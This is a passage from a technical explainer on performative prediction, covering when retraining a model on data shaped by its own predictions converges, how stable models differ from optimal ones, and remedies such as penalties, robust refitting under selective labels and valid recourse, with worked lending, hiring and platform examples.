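The result also holds when several institutions influence the same people. Farina and Perdomo compare it with an earlier theorem for ordinary retraining in this setting, which required the square root of the sum of the institutions' squared ρ values to be below 1. Four lenders with a ρ of 0.5 each would fail that condition. If each lender instead uses a low-regret algorithm, their joint history of models is stable in the sense that no lender could do better by switching to a single fixed model.

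A stable mixture guarantees less than a stable model. Refitting on the data that any one model in the mixture produces may still give a different model, and two identical applicants may get different decisions. The theory also assumes that people respond to the particular model drawn for them. This fits a school that offers help after seeing a score, but applicants who game a rule have to act before the decision. If they know only that the lender will draw a model at random, they will respond to the whole mixture, which the guarantee does not cover. For it to apply, the lender would have to draw the model first and then let applicants see it.

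The institution also has reason to limit the number of models it tries out on real people. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo reduce this number to roughly d log(1/τ), where d is the number of parameters and τ is the amount of possible improvement the institution is willing to forgo. With ten parameters and τ = 0.01, this is about 46 deployments, compared with about 10,000 for gradient descent on a general convex loss, ignoring constants and smaller factors in both cases. They also prove that when high accuracy is required, no method can do much better in the worst case.

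Their algorithm repeatedly narrows the set of candidate models. The institution deploys a model from the middle of the set, collects data, and calculates the average gradient of the loss. Because the loss is convex, this gradient identifies a part of the set, typically about half, in which no model could do better on these data than the deployed one. The algorithm discards that part and repeats the process with the rest. When very little is left, it calculates how much weight to give each deployed model in the mixture, without further deployments.

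If ρ is at most 1 and the parameters are bounded, the institution can replace this mixture with a single model. Farina and Perdomo prove that averaging the parameters with the mixture's weights gives a model that is stable up to the same τ. This works at ρ = 1, where ordinary retraining can fail, and it doesn't take longer as ρ approaches 1. But the guarantee requires a convex loss, and they construct a non-convex one for which every mixture leaves room to improve by at least 1/4. The guarantee therefore does not extend to neural networks in general, because their losses are usually not convex in the parameters.

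### When the population also changes for other reasons

The analysis so far has assumed that the model causes every change in the data. Lee and Zrnic let it cause only some of them. In round t, a share q of the data comes from a population Pₜ that ignores the model but may change over time, and the rest comes from D(θ):

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − q)D(θ) + qPₜ.

Retraining settles more easily when some people ignore the model. If they supply a share q of the data, which may vary between rounds, each refit multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − q)εβ/γ. For example, if ρ = εβ/γ is 1.5 and half of the data comes from these people, the factor is at most 0.75.

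A change in Pₜ also moves the stable model, which makes it harder for retraining to reach. Suppose again that half of people respond to the forecast θ and have an outcome of 1 + 1.5θ, while the other half have an outcome of p whatever the forecast. The stable forecast is 4 if p = 1 and 6 if p = 2. This change in p raises the average outcome by only 0.5 at any given forecast, but it raises the stable forecast by 2, because people's responses to a higher forecast raise the outcome further. Retraining can follow such movements if they are small. Lee and Zrnic bound the total extra loss, compared with always using the current stable model, by a constant times the initial distance plus the total distance that the stable model moves.

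The paper also reports a simulation based on credit card data from 30,000 people. When the outside population changed at random in every round, retraining did better if that population's share fell quickly. When the outside population stayed the same, a larger share helped. A lender with many customers who ignore its model can therefore expect stability only if those customers don't change much.

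### A signal that the model does not affect

Hardt obtains convergence for strong responses by making a more specific assumption about the outcome. His example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and shows those with high predictions more prominently, so that people watch them longer. He assumes that when the platform deploys a model h, the average outcome at each feature value x is

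E[y | x] = s(x) + b·h(x).

The stable signal s(x), here the watch time due to the video's quality, does not depend on the model. The number b measures how strongly a prediction reinforces itself. The model may also change how common each feature value is, as long as no values disappear and no new ones appear.

The platform minimises the squared loss plus a penalty of δh(x)², and its model can take any value at each x. Refitting then gives

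fₜ₊₁ = (s + b·fₜ)/(1 + δ).

This converges to s/(1 + δ − b) if the absolute value of b is below 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty ensures convergence however strong the positive feedback is. The limit is a multiple of the stable signal, so it ranks the videos by quality.

Suppose two videos have signals of 1 and 2, with b = 3 and δ = 4, and the first model predicts 5 for the worse video and 1 for the better one. Over the next five rounds, the prediction for the worse video falls to 3.2, 2.12, 1.47, 1.08 and 0.85, while the other stays at 1. The ranking is correct by the fifth round, and the predictions approach 0.5 and 1. Without the penalty, they would have grown without limit.

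With the penalty, however, retraining settles on a model whose predictions are too low. People watch the videos for 2.5 and 5 units, five times as long as predicted. The model is also not performatively stable for the original loss. The only model that is, s/(1 − b), predicts −0.5 and −1, which are impossible watch times and would reverse the ranking. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that, in general, extra regularization can eliminate meaningful equilibria. In this example, the penalty replaces a useless equilibrium with a useful ranking, but a lender that needs correct probabilities would have to rescale the results.

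Hardt shows how the platform can work out b from three consecutive models, since in his model each change in the predictions is b/(1 + δ) times the one before. The worse video's prediction fell by 1.8 and then by 1.08. The ratio is 0.6 and 1 + δ is 5, so b = 0.6 × 5 = 3. If the signal or the feedback changes over time, this calculation no longer identifies b.

The ranking also depends on b being the same for all videos. Hardt's formula for varying feedback gives a limit of s(x)/(1 + δ − b(x)). If b is 4 for the worse video and 1 for the better one, their predictions approach 1 and 0.5, so the worse video stays ranked higher. A platform that promotes some kinds of content more effectively than others could therefore settle on the wrong ranking.

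Gaming of features fits Hardt's assumption only in a special case. When all the bank's applicants add $2,000 of borrowed money, the repayment rate falls by 0.1 at every balance, whereas the simple formula requires an effect proportional to the forecast at each balance. Hardt also proves a more general version, in which the effect at one feature value can depend on the model's predictions at others, as long as the effect is linear in the model. Uniform gaming of a linear rule satisfies this if the old relation between balance and repayment is linear and balances have no fixed limits, because the repayment rate at a given balance then falls in proportion to the rule's slope. But in this case retraining settles after a round or two anyway.

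The general version doesn't cover uneven gaming, because the noise in the employer's test scores grows with the square of the weight. A penalty can still help there. Adding 0.5θ² to the employer's squared loss ends the cycle at k = 3, and the slope settles at about 0.37. Cut-offs violate the assumption because they leave some scores empty, such as those from 30 to 49 among the hundred applicants, and because the repayment rate at the cut-off depends on who moves there, which does not change linearly with the rule.

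## Is a model that retraining no longer changes also the most accurate one?

Usually it isn't. Retraining leaves a performatively stable model unchanged, but the most accurate model is the performatively optimal one. For a stable model θₛ and an optimal model θₒ,

θₛ minimises Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) over θ, 
θₒ minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over θ.

The population stays the same in the first line while the lender compares models, but changes with each model in the second. A stable model's performative risk can therefore be higher than the optimal model's, but never lower. An optimal model can also exist where no stable one does. Farina and Perdomo point this out for the earlier school example, where a constant forecast of 1/2 is optimal.

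### What a refit leaves out

A new model's performative risk is its risk on the current data plus the change in risk when people respond to it. *Performative Power*, a 2022 paper on how much a firm can influence the people it makes predictions about, calls reducing the first part *learning* and reducing the second *steering*. A lender that refits its model on its latest data is only learning, because refitting doesn't account for how borrowers will respond to the new model.

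The same gap appears if the lender adjusts a model slightly. The adjustment affects the risk directly, by changing the forecasts, and indirectly, by changing the population. At a stable model that isn't at the edge of the allowed range, the direct effect is zero. If the indirect effect isn't also zero, a small adjustment in the right direction would lower the performative risk. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, say retraining can fail to find the best model because it ignores this indirect effect.

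### Why the lender stops at 60

In the earlier example of a hundred loan applicants, a lender that starts with a cut-off of 50 and keeps refitting stops at 60, where it misjudges 10% of them.

Each row of the table is a set of data, and each column is a cut-off the lender might test on it. Each number is how many applicants out of a hundred the cut-off would misjudge.

| Cut-off in use when the data arose | Test 50 | Test 51 | Test 60 | Test 70 |
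|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 51 | 19 | 19 | 10 | 20 |
| 60 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the lender refits, it compares cut-offs along a row. The errors it will see after deployment are those on the diagonal, which are 20, 19, 10 and 0.

In the row for 60, the cut-offs of 50, 51 and 60 tie because nobody is left with a score from 40 to 59. The lender keeps its current cut-off when there is a tie. A cut-off of 70 looks twice as bad because it would reject 20 people who repay: 11 with a score of exactly 60 and 9 with scores from 61 to 69. The lender cannot tell from these data that a cut-off of 70 would make no errors once people responded to it.

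All eleven whole-number cut-offs from 60 to 70 are stable, and the error falls by one percentage point with each step, from 10% at 60 to zero at 70. Retraining from 50 stops at 60, the first stable cut-off it reaches and the least accurate of them.

Starting with a higher cut-off helps only if the lender doesn't set it too high. With a cut-off of 71, the person who originally had 50 points can't reach it and is wrongly rejected. On these data, a cut-off of 50 makes no errors, so refitting moves the cut-off straight back to 50, and it starts rising to 60 again.

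Researchers nevertheless often aim for stability because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, checking it takes less information. The lender can check that a model is stable using only the data that this model produced, which is one row of the table, but to check that it is optimal, the lender generally needs the whole diagonal, including entries for models it has never used. *From Fairness to Infinity*, a 2024 paper on prediction in changing social networks, describes this as the difference between hindsight and a counterfactual.

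### An employer that should rely less on a test

The gap between stable and optimal models doesn't depend on cut-offs or ties. Consider again the employer who forecasts skill from a test that applicants can game, and suppose that without gaming the score would equal skill exactly. Skill q has mean 0 and variance 1. If the employer gives the score a weight of θ, applicants show a score of

x = q + θg,

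where gaming ability g is independent of skill and also has mean 0 and variance 1. (A positive average would only change the intercept.) The forecast is θx, so the error is (1 − θ)q − θ²g, and the performative risk is

PR(θ) = (1 − θ)² + θ⁴.

The first term is the loss from giving real skill too little weight, and the second is the loss from the gaming that the weight encourages.

On the old records, ERM gives a weight of 1, which makes no errors. After people respond, this weight has a risk of 1, no better than ignoring the test and forecasting average skill for everyone. Retraining settles, as before, at a weight of 0.682, with a risk of 0.318. To find the best weight, the employer has to minimise PR(θ) itself. Setting its derivative to zero gives 2θ³ + θ = 1, so the best weight is 0.590. Its risk is 0.289, about 9% below that of the stable weight.

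Frankel and Kartik use the same numbers as an example. The table splits the loss as they do, into the error that remains with the best linear use of the scores and the extra error from using the scores differently.

| Weight on the test | Error with the best use of the scores | Extra error | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the test) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.590 (optimal) | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
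| 0.682 (stable) | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 1 (ERM on old records) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

At the stable weight, the employer makes the best use of its scores, but gaming has made them fairly noisy. The optimal weight is lower, which makes the scores less noisy, although the employer then makes slightly poor use of them. The error from this poor use is zero at the stable weight and grows very slowly at first, so a small reduction in the weight removes much more error than it adds. Lowering the weight from 0.682 to 0.672 reduces the error from noisy scores by about 0.0064 and adds only 0.0004 from poor use. Frankel and Kartik prove that in their linear model the optimal weight is always below every positive stable weight, whether or not gaming ability is correlated with skill.

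To benefit from this, the employer has to commit to the lower weight. Once applicants have responded to 0.590, refitting on their scores gives 0.742, which would lower the risk on those scores from 0.289 to 0.258. But if the employer adopts 0.742, the next applicants game the test more and the risk rises to 0.370, higher than if it had kept the stable weight. The employer therefore has to turn down this apparent improvement every time, and applicants have to believe that it will. If they expect it to adopt the higher weight, they will prepare for that weight from the start.

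In game theory, the stable weight is the employer's choice in a Nash equilibrium, where employer and applicants choose at the same time, while the optimal weight is the employer's choice as a Stackelberg leader, who moves first and anticipates how applicants will respond.

A single firm in a competitive market may be unable to reduce gaming by lowering the weight it gives a test. Suppose many employers use the same test with a weight of 0.682, and one small employer switches to 0.590. Applicants game the test as much as before, because one employer hardly matters to them, and that employer's risk rises from 0.318 to 0.330. Frankel and Kartik therefore also read the stable weight as a prediction of what a competitive market will do. In such a market, only a regulator or an agreement between the firms could establish the lower weight.

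How much commitment helps depends on how people game the model. If they respond three times as strongly (k = 3 in the earlier version of this example), the optimal weight is 1/3, with a risk of 0.56, and the stable weight is 0.40, with a risk of 0.60. Full retraining ends up alternating between two weights with risks of 5.2 and 0.76 instead of settling at the stable weight, so most of the gain from committing to the optimal weight comes from ending this cycle.

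The gap can be much larger if the least skilled people game the most. Suppose gaming ability is almost exactly the opposite of skill and k is just above 1/4. A weight of 2 then roughly halves the differences between people's scores, and multiplying the scores by 2 restores them almost perfectly. But refitting on these scores gives a weight slightly above 2, which narrows the differences further, so the next refit raises the weight again. The only stable weight is close to 4, where gaming has nearly erased the differences. Frankel and Kartik show that in this limit the optimal rule makes almost no error, while the stable rule does hardly better than ignoring the score.

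This conclusion also assumes that the employer cares only about what the score would have been without gaming. If being good at preparing for a test also makes someone better at the job, gaming reveals something useful, and the conclusion can reverse if the employer values that ability enough.

### When the most accurate model exaggerates

When forecasts partly fulfil themselves, the optimal model can give more weight to the data than the stable one does. The bank in the earlier example had two groups of borrowers, with repayment rates of 70% and 30%. Suppose it forecasts a rate of 0.5 + θ for the first group and 0.5 − θ for the second, and the resulting loan terms push the true rates apart, to 0.7 + 0.25θ and 0.3 − 0.25θ. A formula from Perdomo and colleagues then gives a stable θ of 0.2/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.27, and an optimal θ of 0.2/(1 − 2 × 0.25), or 0.4.

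| Model | Forecasts | True repayment rates | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on old records | 70% and 30% | 75% and 25% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 76.7% and 23.3% | 76.7% and 23.3% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 90% and 10% | 80% and 20% | 0.170 |

The optimal model has the lowest loss even though its forecasts are wrong by ten percentage points for both groups. By exaggerating the difference between the groups, the bank makes outcomes more predictable, which lowers the loss by more than the forecast errors raise it. Outcomes become more predictable partly because the bank causes more people in the second group to default. The stable model is less accurate as measured by loss, but its forecasts are right on average and it does less harm to the second group.

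In the extreme case, every model is stable, whether good or bad. Miller and colleagues construct an example in which the average outcome always equals the forecast, so retraining leaves any model unchanged. The outcomes also become more variable as the forecast rises, so the optimal model forecasts zero for everyone. Their everyday example is a pupil who hears that a poor exam result is likely, gives up studying and gets a poor result. A school could keep making such forecasts for years without finding evidence in its data that they were wrong.

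*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that an institution can always find accurate predictions of social events efficiently, regardless of how the predictions influence those events. It also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. Neither stability nor low prediction error ensures good outcomes for people, so an institution that cares about those outcomes has to include them in its objective.

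Stability can still be the right target if the institution mainly needs reliable forecasts. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) study ranges that should contain the true outcome with a chosen probability. They want this probability to hold under the stable model because, they argue, institutions retrain their systems until they stabilise. Their guarantee covers how often the ranges contain the true outcome, so it doesn't require the stable model to be the most accurate one.

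### How far apart can the two models be?

If people respond weakly, a stable model can't be far from an optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most

2Lε/γ.

As in the convergence theorem, ε is the sensitivity of the population to the model and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. The new constant L bounds how much the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit while the model stays the same.

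The proof is short. Let d be the distance between θₛ and θₒ, and test the optimal model on the stable model's data. Since θₛ is the best model for those data and the loss is curved, θₒ has a risk there of at least PR(θₛ) + (γ/2)d². On the other hand, the stable model's population differs from the optimal model's own by at most εd, so θₒ has a risk there of at most PR(θₒ) + Lεd. Together,

PR(θₛ) + (γ/2)d² ≤ PR(θₒ) + Lεd.

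PR(θₒ) is no higher than PR(θₛ), so (γ/2)d² ≤ Lεd, which gives the bound. By the same inequality, the difference in risk can't exceed Lεd − (γ/2)d², so it is at most L²ε²/(2γ). Halving the strength of the response divides this limit by four if the other constants stay the same.

The bound is uninformative when it exceeds the distance between any two models the institution would consider. This happens easily because L can be large. In the employer example, suppose skill and gaming ability are roughly normal but never more than three standard deviations from average, and the weight must be between 0 and 1. Then L is about 8.5, ε is about 0.8 and γ is 2, so the bound is about 6.8. Two weights between 0 and 1 can't be more than 1 apart, and the real distance is 0.09. If skill had no upper limit, L would be infinite and the bound wouldn't apply.

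Miller and colleagues give an example in which the stable model is the worst one available. With convenient numbers, the outcome is z = 0.75θ, the loss is −θz + θ²/2, and θ has to be between −1 and 1. If the institution deploys θ, the best response to the resulting z is 0.75θ. Each refit therefore shrinks the parameter by a quarter, and retraining converges to 0, the only stable model. But the performative risk is

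PR(θ) = −0.75θ² + 0.5θ² = −0.25θ²,

which is highest at 0 and lowest at −1 and 1. With z held fixed, a value of θ closer to zero always looks slightly better, because it reduces the penalty θ²/2 by more than it costs in the first term. In reality z shrinks along with θ, so every round of retraining makes the institution worse off.

The response in this example is weak enough for the convergence theorem to apply, as ρ is 0.75. So retraining can converge, as it does here, and still end at the worst model. With L equal to 1, the distance bound is 1.5, which rules out no allowed model because they are all within 1 of the stable one. Widening the range for θ can make the difference in risk arbitrarily large.

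These cases are constructed, so we can't tell from them how large the gap is for real lenders. Miller and colleagues also compared methods in the credit-scoring simulation introduced by Perdomo and colleagues. Methods that aim for the optimum were clearly more accurate than gradual retraining, even when people responded very weakly (ε = 0.0001). They take this as evidence that stable models are much worse than optimal ones. But at that strength, a weight of 10 moves a feature by only 0.001, so the stable and optimal models face almost the same data. More likely, gradual retraining was less accurate because it had not yet reached the stable model. With a very strong response (ε = 100), gradual retraining hardly improved after about 10,000 samples, while a method that first estimated people's response lost only a little accuracy. This is better evidence of a large gap, though it comes from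 an extreme setting.

### Can a penalty close the gap?

In *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, Kabra and Patel (2024) compare stable and optimal models in a simple setting, a forecast of a single quantity under squared loss. Retraining leads to the optimal model if the forecast moves only the average outcome, and moves it by less than the forecast itself changes, but the stable and optimal models differ if the forecast also affects how widely the outcomes spread.

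Suppose a website forecasts attendance at a festival, in hundreds of people. A high forecast attracts visitors, so a forecast of θ leads to an average attendance of 10 + 0.5θ. These extra visitors are harder to predict, so the standard deviation of attendance is 1 + 0.5θ. Retraining settles at a forecast of 20, which is correct on average. But the standard deviation is then 11, so the expected squared error is 121. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 9. Average attendance is then 14.5, so the forecast is too low by 5.5 on average, but the standard deviation falls to 5.5. The expected squared error is 5.5² + 5.5² = 60.5, half that of the stable forecast.

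Kabra and Patel give the general formula for this case:

PR(θₛ) − PR(θₒ) = PR(θₒ) · σ²/(1 − m)².

Here m is how much the average outcome rises per unit of the forecast, and σ is how much the standard deviation rises. Both are 0.5 in the example, so the stable forecast has twice the lowest possible risk. If σ were zero, the two risks would be equal. If m were 0.9 with the same σ, the stable forecast would have 26 times the lowest risk, because strong feedback on the average makes the stable forecast very high.

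A penalty on large forecasts can close the gap. If the website adds 0.61θ² to its squared loss, each refit gives (10 + 0.5θ)/1.61, and retraining settles at 9, the optimal forecast. The employer can close its gap by adding 0.348θ² to its loss at every refit, which makes the weight on the test settle at 0.590. Always refitting with this penalty is also a practical way for the employer to commit to the lower weight.

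However, the penalty has to be the right size. If the employer adds 2θ² instead, the weight settles at about 0.32 and the risk is 0.47, compared with 0.318 without a penalty. Kabra and Patel acknowledge that their formula for the penalty requires knowing how people respond. They suggest estimating part of this from the variance of the data, and leave a method that adapts by itself to future work.

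In other cases, a penalty moves the model away from the one with the lowest loss. The bank with two groups of borrowers would need a larger θ than the stable one to minimise its loss, so it would have to reward large weights by subtracting 0.25θ² from its training loss. In Hardt's model of a video platform, suppose a video's quality contributes 1 unit of watch time and each unit of predicted watch time adds 0.5. Retraining without a penalty settles at a prediction of 2, which is also optimal if the noise doesn't depend on the prediction. With a penalty of 0.5 times the squared prediction, it settles at 1, while people watch for 1.5 units.

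Kabra and Patel propose a different penalty to reduce errors that come from small samples. If the website refits on the same number of new records each time, its forecasts keep scattering around the stable one, no matter how many rounds it runs. Feedback increases this scatter. In their formula for a forecast that moves only the average, the long-run variance is 1/(1 − m²) times what it would be without feedback, which is 1.33 times for m = 0.5 and 5.3 times for m = 0.9. The website can remove the scatter by penalising the squared change from its previous forecast, (θ − θₜ)², and increasing this penalty every round. But this doesn't move the stable forecast, because there is no change to penalise there, so the festival website would still end up at 20, with twice the error of the best forecast.

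## How often, and on which data, should a model be retrained?

The theory of retraining assumes that people respond fully before each refit and that the lender then learns everyone's outcome. In practice, borrowers may take months to adjust, and the lender can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The lender therefore has to decide how long to wait between refits and which records to use.

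### Who moves first

In the standard model, the bank commits to a rule and applicants respond to it. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that in practice, who moves first depends on who adapts faster. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers do best by writing messages that get past that filter. But if its owner retrains it every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers have to anticipate how retraining on their new messages will change the filter. In effect, the spammers move first and the filter follows. Some ride-hailing drivers have used this order to their advantage by logging off together, waiting for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then coming back.

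Zrnic and colleagues show with a regression example that both sides can gain when the people move first. Suppose the outcome equals a feature plus noise, and the feature has mean 0 and variance 1. The company forecasts θx, without an intercept, and people can add up to 3 to the feature without changing the outcome. If everyone adds μ, the expected squared error, apart from the noise, is

(1 − θ)² + θ²μ².

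The company's best weight for a given μ is therefore 1/(1 + μ²). If the company moves first, people add the full 3 whatever positive weight it chooses, so its best weight is 0.1. Its error is then 0.9, and people raise their forecasts by only 0.3. If people move first, they know that a larger μ will lead to a lower weight. Their gain is μ/(1 + μ²), which is highest at μ = 1. The company then chooses a weight of 0.5, its error falls to 0.5, and people gain 0.5.

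This result holds only if the model has no intercept and people act together, as the drivers did. With an intercept, the company could subtract the common increase, and the order would make no difference. If applicants act separately, none of them can influence the refitted weight and each has an incentive to add 3, so the company ends up at 0.1 again.

In other cases the institution does better by moving first, as the employer did when it committed to a lower weight on a test. It loses that advantage if it refits faster than applicants adapt, but refitting slowly isn't enough to gain it. In Zrnic and colleagues' analysis, the slow-moving company instead tries slightly different rules and compares their losses after people have adapted to each one.

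### When people adapt slowly

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a *transition map*, in which the new population depends on both the new model and the previous population:

dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ).

If the response isn't too strong, the population eventually settles under any model that stays in use. Brown and colleagues call a model optimal if it has the lowest loss on the population it leads to in the long run.

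Retraining can be less stable than it looks when past outcomes affect later ones. Suppose the average outcome in each round is 1 plus 0.6 times the previous average plus 0.6 times the forecast. Raising the forecast by 1 raises the outcome by 0.6 in the first round. A lender that measured only this effect would expect retraining to converge, since 0.6 is below 1. But part of the increase carries over into later rounds, and the total effect of keeping the higher forecast is 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5. If the lender retrains every round, each change in the forecast is 1.2 times the one before, and the forecasts grow without limit. Brown and colleagues show that both coefficients in this example have to be below 0.5 for retraining to converge.

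Slow adaptation can also stabilize the model. In the earlier example, the employer's weight on the test kept alternating between a high and a low value. Suppose instead that only half of the population adapts to the new weight in each round, while the other half still looks like the previous round's population. If the employer refits every round, its weight goes from 1 to 0.18, 0.29, 0.39 and 0.41, and settles at 0.40. If it waits until nearly everyone has adapted before each refit, the weight alternates again. Waiting shows the employer more clearly how people respond to its latest weight, but it also lets that response reach full strength.

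In the credit-scoring simulation described earlier, Brown and colleagues compared retraining every round with waiting three rounds between refits. They divided the applicants into three groups, which responded to the current model, the previous one and the one before that. For weak and moderate responses, waiting required fewer refits, but retraining every round converged in less time. Accuracy was high long before the models stopped changing. With the strongest response, accuracy rose much more slowly with waiting. Waiting did little to help applicants who heard about new models late. Over the first ten rounds with moderate responses, the best-informed group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the worst-informed group when the model was retrained every round, and 2.09% more with waiting. In an earlier version of the paper, Brown and colleagues also found that very strong responses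 made the models cycle, which did not happen in the corresponding simulation without memory.

The choice also depends on how hard it is to collect records and release models. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, compare *greedy* deployment, which releases a new model after every record, with *lazy* deployment, which makes many small updates before each release. In their simulations, greedy deployment did better when people responded weakly, and lazy deployment did better when they responded strongly. Ignoring constants, greedy deployment needs about 100 records and 100 releases to reduce the expected squared distance from the stable model to 0.01. A lazy schedule in which the number of records per release grows with the square of the round number needs roughly 1,000 records but only 10 releases. These guarantees assume that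 people respond immediately. Li and Wai (2021), in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, prove that updating after every record can also converge when people adapt gradually, with an expected squared distance inversely proportional to the number of updates.

### When the lender sees outcomes only for accepted people

A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it gives them a loan. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*, where a label is a recorded outcome. Data on accepted people can therefore show that a cut-off is too low, but not that it is too high. Suppose the lender with a hundred applicants starts with a cut-off of 80. The ten people with original scores from 50 to 59 would repay, but they can't reach 80. If the lender knew everyone's outcome, it would lower the cut-off to 50 at the next refit. But it sees only the people it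 accepted, who all repay, so it has no reason to change the cut-off. If it starts at 50 instead, it sees the defaults and raises the cut-off as before.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on accepted people can produce a model as wrong as the allowed range permits. In the paper's example, everyone has a positive outcome, 90% of people have a feature value of −1, and 10% have a value of 1. The model has a single weight, which can't be negative, and a higher weight raises the forecast for the 10% and lowers it for everyone else. If the model is fitted to everyone's outcomes, the best weight is zero. But any positive weight leads the institution to accept only the 10%, and refitting on them gives the highest allowed weight. Nobody in this example responds to the model, so the error comes entirely from the missing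 outcomes of the people who were rejected.

Their remedy uses the features of rejected people, which the lender does know. For accepted people it computes the ordinary loss. For rejected people it assumes only that the probability of repayment lies between a lower limit l(x) and an upper limit u(x). The expected loss is highest at one of these limits, and the procedure minimizes a smooth function that is never below this worst case. For logistic regression, one such refit differs from a refit with all outcomes by at most

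κ = (R/γ) · E[(1 − O)(u(x) − l(x))].

O is 1 for accepted people and 0 for the others, R is the largest possible length of the feature vector, and γ is again the minimum curvature of the loss. If ordinary retraining with all outcomes would converge to a stable model with a factor ρ below 1, the robust version ends up within κ/(1 − ρ) of that model. For example, if R equals γ, the lender rejects 40% of applicants, the limits are 0.1 apart and ρ is 0.5, the distance is at most 0.08. If the lender knows nothing about rejected people, the limits are 0 and 1, and the distance can be as large as 0.8. The robust models may keep moving within this distance, since the theorem doesn't guarantee that they converge.

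Records from an earlier model can narrow the limits on a rejected applicant's probability of repaying. If that probability changes by at most 0.15 per unit of distance between applicants, and accepted applicants half a unit away repay with probability 0.4, the rejected applicant's probability is between 0.325 and 0.475. This works best when people's responses to the model don't change how features relate to outcomes. If they do, the lender has to widen the limits to allow for changes since it used the earlier model.

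Valdrighi and colleagues tested the procedure in a lending simulation where the lender's decisions changed people's credit scores. After 400 rounds, the average gap between the limits for rejected people had fallen to 0.08. The robust procedure got closer to the stable model than any alternative that had no access to the missing outcomes. A method that combined data from earlier deployments without accounting for rejected people did no better than retraining on the latest accepted applicants.

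The lender can't determine the 0.15 figure from accepted people alone. In a further experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random. Some of these applicants will default, but the lender also sees outcomes for people its usual rule would have rejected. The estimate may not need to be exact. When the researchers used values up to 50% too high or too low, the distance from the stable model varied between 0.159 and 0.282, but the risk stayed at 0.336.

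### When the model makes its own labels

An institution may also fill in missing outcomes with its own model's predictions and then retrain on these labels. Xie and Zhang (2024) study this practice in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*. They assume that people really improve when they change their features, so the relation between features and qualification stays the same.

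Suppose the training data contain two qualified and two unqualified people. Four new applicants improve enough for the model to accept them, although only three become qualified. The model labels all four as qualified. Human reviewers add one qualified and one unqualified person, so seven of the ten people in the data are now labeled qualified, up from two of four. The next model accepts applicants more readily, which adds still more qualified labels.

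Xie and Zhang prove that, under their assumptions, the expected acceptance rate rises every round. If human labels are rare enough compared with the model's own, the institution eventually accepts everyone. In their experiments, the acceptance rate often approached 100% with one human label for every 20 model labels. The share of qualified people can fall at the same time, because a more generous rule gives people less reason to improve. That share stays at or above its level before anyone responded, since people in this model can only improve.

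The institution can stop this process by choosing labels at random, using the model's estimated probabilities. If the model estimates that a person has a 60% chance of being qualified, the institution labels that person as qualified with probability 0.6 instead of always doing so. Applicants who have improved then no longer add too many positive labels. However, this doesn't correct bias in the original human labels, and it relies on the old probabilities still being right. If applicants game their features, the model will overestimate their chances, and the institution will label too many of them as qualified.

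### Which records to keep

Refitting only on the latest round keeps the data current, but it can make the model overcorrect. If the employer with the alternating weight instead refits on all rounds, including the original records, the weight goes from 1 to 0.18, 0.24, 0.29, 0.32 and 0.34, and slowly approaches 0.40. Each new round has less influence than the one before, which ends the cycle but also slows the correction.

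Pooling works less well when the relation between features and outcomes has changed. After the bank's applicants borrowed $2,000 each, the repayment rate was 0.1 lower at every balance. A single line fitted to equal numbers of old and new records would be about 0.04 too high, on average, for the new applicants. A line fitted to the new records alone would be right. If applicants had saved the money instead, both sets of records would follow the same line. The bank would then gain by pooling them, because the new records also cover higher balances.

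Records from before people responded to the model remain useful even when they no longer describe current applicants. A lender that knows how people respond can use these records to work out how a new cut-off would perform, as in the example of the hundred applicants. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) proves that, for certain kinds of response, a lender can estimate a model's performative risk without bias from the original data alone. The lender should therefore store old records with the date and the model in use at the time, even if it leaves them out of ordinary refits.

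### Advice that the next model invalidates

Lenders and employers sometimes tell rejected applicants what to change to be accepted. Researchers call this *recourse*. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, point out that if many people follow the advice, the retrained model may reject them again.

In the earlier hiring example, the company forecast skill as (C + P)/2 from past training C and open-source contributions P. Suppose it invites everyone with a forecast of at least zero, the average. It tells an applicant with C = −1 and P = −1 to raise P to 1. If all rejected applicants follow such advice exactly, they end up on the line C + P = 0, where there is hardly anyone else. Their skill hasn't changed, and it is below average at every point on the line. A sufficiently flexible model fitted to the new records will therefore forecast below-average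 skill for them, and the company will reject them all again.

Advising people to change only the causes of the outcome is safer, but it can also fail. In an example from König and colleagues, an applicant's skill depends on having a degree and on autonomy, which isn't measured. Among people without a degree, the company can recognize the skilled ones by their activity on GitHub, a website for sharing code. It rejects the rest and advises them to get a degree. A degree does help, but these people have low autonomy, so only 18% of them become qualified, whereas 55% of those who already had degrees are qualified. Once the people who followed the advice make up a fifth of the records, the refitted model rejects everyone with a degree.

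König and colleagues prove that, when there is no unmeasured confounder, advice stays valid if neither the model nor the advice uses effects of the outcome. If the model uses effects, the advice must still concern only causes, and a further condition must hold. One possibility is that the unmeasured influences on the outcome and its effects are drawn afresh before people reapply, as with someone's mood on the day of an examination. Another is that the features contain the same information about these influences before and after the change, as in many simple models, including linear ones with additive noise.

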